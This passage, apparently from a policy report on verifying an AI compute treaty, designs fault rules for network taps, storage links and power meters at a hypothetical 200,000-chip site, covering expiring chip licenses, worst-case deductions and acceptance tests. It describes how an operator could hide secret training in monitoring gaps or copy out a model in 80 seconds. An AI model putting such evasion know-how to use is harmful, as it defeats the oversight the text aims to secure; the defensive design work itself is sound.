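Regulators use these figures to check compliance with emissions trading programs, so a plant doesn't want to overreport. According to the EPA (2021), the US environmental regulator, this gives plants a reason to keep missing data to a minimum. Measurements covered 99.4 percent of the hours that plants reported from 2015 to 2019, but without a comparable group of plants that faced no penalty, nobody can tell how much the rule contributed to that result. Another rule in the eCFR counts readings from a certified backup monitor as if they came from the main one, which encourages plants to install a spare.

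The rule has a loophole that would matter more in a treaty. A plant that runs all year can miss 438 hours of monitoring data and still have 95 percent availability. If each gap lasts less than a day, the plant fills it with the average of the hours on either side, even if it emitted far more in between. An AI operator could likewise do ordinary work before and after a gap and secret work during it. A treaty should therefore require worst-case assumptions from the first minute of a gap.

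Suppose a treaty gave each site a yearly allowance of training operations, and the meter on a 10-megawatt feeder failed for a day. The feeder supplies about 7,100 chips, which would normally perform about 2.5 × 10^23 operations in a day. The treaty would deduct from the allowance the most they could perform, 1.2 × 10^24, which assumes full speed on 8-bit numbers. No secret job on that feeder could have used more, so the operator would gain no computing by breaking the meter.

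An honest operator would have about five times as much deducted from its allowance as its chips had probably used. That would give the verifier a reason to break the meter, so the operator should get the deduction back if the verifier's equipment turns out to be at fault. The deduction could also be much smaller if the other meters allow a good estimate of what the chips used.

This approach doesn't work for model theft. Sulfur emissions add up, so a plant that overreports in one month offsets some of what it hid in another, but an operator can't offset a stolen model this way. A 100-gigabit-per-second link could copy out a 1-terabyte model in 80 seconds and more than 1,000 copies in a day, but the first copy does nearly all the harm. The pessimistic assumption for any gap longer than 80 seconds would be that a model had been copied out, and the treaty would have to treat every such gap as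 a violation or excuse them all.

### Chip licenses that expire

Some researchers want to build the time limit into the AI chips. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a license that lets one particular chip run for a set number of clock cycles. The chip counts down as it works and halts at zero unless it has another license. Manufacturers could add this to existing chips by updating their firmware, the software built into the hardware. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) puts the check in thousands of tiny circuits spread across each new chip. An attacker would have to disable most of these circuits without damaging the chip.

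Such a license is a fail-closed rule with a grace period. If the chips lose contact with the licensing authority, they keep working until their allowance runs out. Petrie's 2025 design would make licenses last for days, so that people have time to restore contact by satellite or deliver new licenses on a storage device. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that a chip could continue at reduced capacity after its allowance runs out, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) mentions a severe slowdown as an alternative to shutdown.

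A grace period of days is too long for the imaginary facility. Petrie's sample license from 2024 allows 10^15 clock cycles, which would last an H100 about six days at 2 billion cycles a second. If each of the facility's 200,000 chips had one license, together they could perform about 4 × 10^25 operations before stopping, slightly more than Meta used to train Llama 3.1-405B. An operator that stored several licenses per chip could continue longer. To prevent such stockpiling, Petrie suggests requiring proof that a chip has used its old licenses before it gets new ones.

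A power cut could also erase the grace period. In the 2025 design, a chip's allowance starts at zero whenever the chip is switched on. If the communication lines were down too, the chips couldn't restart, no matter how much time their licenses had left.

*No Backdoors No Kill Switches No Spyware*, by the chipmaker NVIDIA, objects to the whole idea, arguing that kill switches create single points of failure. NVIDIA has a commercial interest in selling chips without them, but Petrie acknowledges a version of the problem, since the chips would stop permanently if an attacker destroyed every copy of the keys that sign licenses. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups of the keys in several places and requiring signatures from several parties, so that a thief can't issue licenses with one stolen key.

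Requiring several signatures makes theft harder but sabotage easier. If both governments have to sign, either can shut down the other's chips by doing nothing. This reverses the advice from Baker and colleagues that several parties should approve any enforcement. Requiring any two of three signatures, with a neutral party as the third signer, would be safer.

Licenses built into the hardware are also years away. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop on-chip metering, and another four years to deploy it widely. A firmware version could arrive sooner, but it is vulnerable to physical attacks, and a treaty has to assume that a hostile state has the chips in its own building. Neither version would stop an operator from copying out a finished model. For now, time limits have to rely on taps, meters and people.

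### A design for the imaginary facility

The table applies these ideas to the site with 200,000 chips. It adds the storage links, which carry model files and checkpoints between the chips and the disks.

| Equipment | When monitoring fails | Permitted gap | Backup | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North-south links | Fails closed automatically | None | A second tap on a parallel link that can carry all the traffic | The link stays closed until its tap works again |
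| Storage links | Fails open, then closes | 1 hour | A second recorder and hashes of the stored files | The operator disconnects the link, and inspectors check the disks |
| Compute fabric | Fails open, then restricts, then stops | 8 hours per fault and 400 tap-hours a year for the site | Power meters, outside taps and spare recorders | A cap of 1 megabyte a second between the affected servers, then power-off after 24 hours or when the yearly total runs out |
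| Power meters | Fails open | 24 hours for one feeder, or 1 hour if no meter works | Batteries and subtraction from other meters | The worst-case deduction from the first minute, then power-off of the unmetered chips |

#### North-south links

A violation can take just 80 seconds, less time than any repair, so these links have no permitted gap. The operator will object that one flaw in the verifier's taps could close every link at once and take the whole site offline. Taps from different suppliers would reduce that risk, and the treaty could allow an emergency reopening if both governments and a third party agreed. The verifier will object that closing the links doesn't stop a secret job that is already running. It needs the power meters to check for such a job.

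#### Storage links

A 400-gigabit storage link can move a 1-terabyte model in 20 seconds, so a violation here could also finish before the equipment is repaired. But the model would still be inside the building, where guards and the outside taps could stop it from leaving. The hour lets a training job save its next checkpoint before the link closes.

The verifier may consider an hour far too long, since someone could save a secret model to a disk and carry it out past a careless guard. The operator's problems start when the link closes, because AI chips fail many times a day and a server that restarts without access to storage can't reload its model. The affected part of the site would gradually stop working.

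#### Compute fabric

Suppose 300 taps each monitor an equal share of the fabric. At the speed assumed earlier, the chips behind them would need 1,042 tap-hours to perform 10^24 operations, the draft treaty's ban threshold. Under the draft's faster assumptions, they would need only 417. Day-long repairs would leave an average of 631 tap-hours unrecorded each year, more than the 417 needed. Eight-hour repairs would reduce the average to 210, so a yearly limit of 400 would leave honest operators some room for a worse-than-average year.

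Adding up all the gaps is deliberately strict, because a cheater could use them together only by moving a secret job from one unmonitored group of chips to another. An operator could reasonably complain that this treats unrelated accidents as parts of one plot. The verifier, however, worries that even one eight-hour gap could hide an experiment close to the draft's monitoring threshold of 10^22 operations. A lower limit would catch more such experiments but require faster repairs.

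#### Power meters

The chips on a 10-megawatt feeder would need about 39 hours to perform 10^24 operations under the draft's faster assumptions, so a 24-hour limit leaves some margin. They would need about 19 hours at the full 8-bit speed used for the worst-case deduction, but real jobs don't reach that speed. The whole site would need 1.4 hours under the draft's assumptions, so the limit falls to one hour if every meter fails. The same one-hour limit should apply to any group of chips that loses both its tap and its meter.

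Operators will dislike the worst-case deduction, particularly for a meter they didn't choose. A verifier might reply that even a working meter leaves a lot of room for secret work, so a treaty shouldn't be lenient about broken ones.

### Acceptance tests

Engineers from both sides should break the equipment on purpose, while the site runs normal work, before either side relies on it. The pass criteria below use the alarm settings suggested earlier.

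| Test | What the testers do | Pass criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Remove power | Cut the supply to an outside tap, then to a feeder meter | The tap's link closes, its traffic moves to the parallel link, and nothing leaves without a hash. The meter keeps recording for 48 hours. |
| Hang the software | Freeze a tap's hashing but let it keep forwarding | An outside tap stops forwarding within one batch of packets. A fabric recorder restarts, and requests a repair if its timer expires three times in ten minutes. |
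| Cut the fiber | Unplug the fiber between a splitter and its recorder | The link keeps working. Within 0.3 seconds, a report shows that the recorder has lost its light, and in which direction. |
| Silence the heartbeat | Block all reports from a healthy tap, then two out of every three | Both cases raise an alarm, but the facility keeps running. The stored reports arrive later with no numbers missing. |
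| Fail two devices at once | Disable the taps on two parallel outside links, then a fabric tap and the meter for the same chips | Both outside links close. The one-hour limit starts for the affected chips, and each dead device has its own alarm. |

During each test on an outside link, the testers should try to send out a large file and measure how much of it arrives. This shows the gap directly, without relying on the device's own records.

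One successful test doesn't prove much. As with the sampling of chips' serial numbers, the testers would need about 300 consecutive passes to be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 1 percent. At a site with 300 taps, they could run that many tests by testing each tap once.

The parties should also run the system for at least a month without deliberate faults and count how often it stops work unnecessarily. They should repeat the power tests every year because batteries wear out. The tests cover only the faults that the testers thought of, so a separate team should try to create an unrecorded gap by any means it can find.

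### Notice, spares and failed parts

Under the fishing rules, the monitoring center contacts the boat after 12 hours without data. A data center needs a much shorter deadline. The operator and the verifier should each have to report a known fault within minutes, even if the cause is unclear.

Planned maintenance should require advance notice and the other side's approval, as removing a tracker from a fishing vessel does. Technicians should work on only one tap in each pair at a time, and never on a day when the operator has said it will finish a training run. Any unrecorded time, including during maintenance, should count toward the yearly total, because otherwise operators could describe any gap as maintenance.

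A truck company facing a repair deadline can choose its own workshop, but a treaty operator may have to wait for the other side's technician. A verifier could then stop the facility by arriving late. To prevent this, the site should keep sealed spares that both parties have already inspected, and the operator's staff should be able to install one while the verifier watches by camera. A stock of 13 spares for every 300 taps would have a 99 percent chance of lasting three months.

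The parties should pick each spare at random, so that neither can arrange for a rigged one to end up in a particular link. They should also have a laboratory take apart some of the unused spares. Cankaya similarly suggests that technicians should be able to swap optical splitters and other analog parts without shutting anything down, so that a part can go to a laboratory at a moment's notice.

Failed parts need a stricter rule. A broken tap may contain the operator's traffic as well as the verifier's secret keys, so neither side can safely let the other take it away. Both should seal it as soon as they remove it, store it in a room that opens only with a key from each side, and open it together by an agreed date. If either side refuses, the other should be free to treat the fault as deliberate.

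The fishing rules also require a boat's home country to check its tracker and investigate possible tampering if the boat falls silent more than three times in a year. The imaginary site expects 26 failures a year, so applying that rule to the site as a whole would start an investigation within about two months. The rule works better for individual taps. If accidental failures were random, at least one of the 300 taps would fail three times in the same year only about once in 30 years, so a third failure within a year should lead to a joint examination of the tap, its power supply and the room around it.
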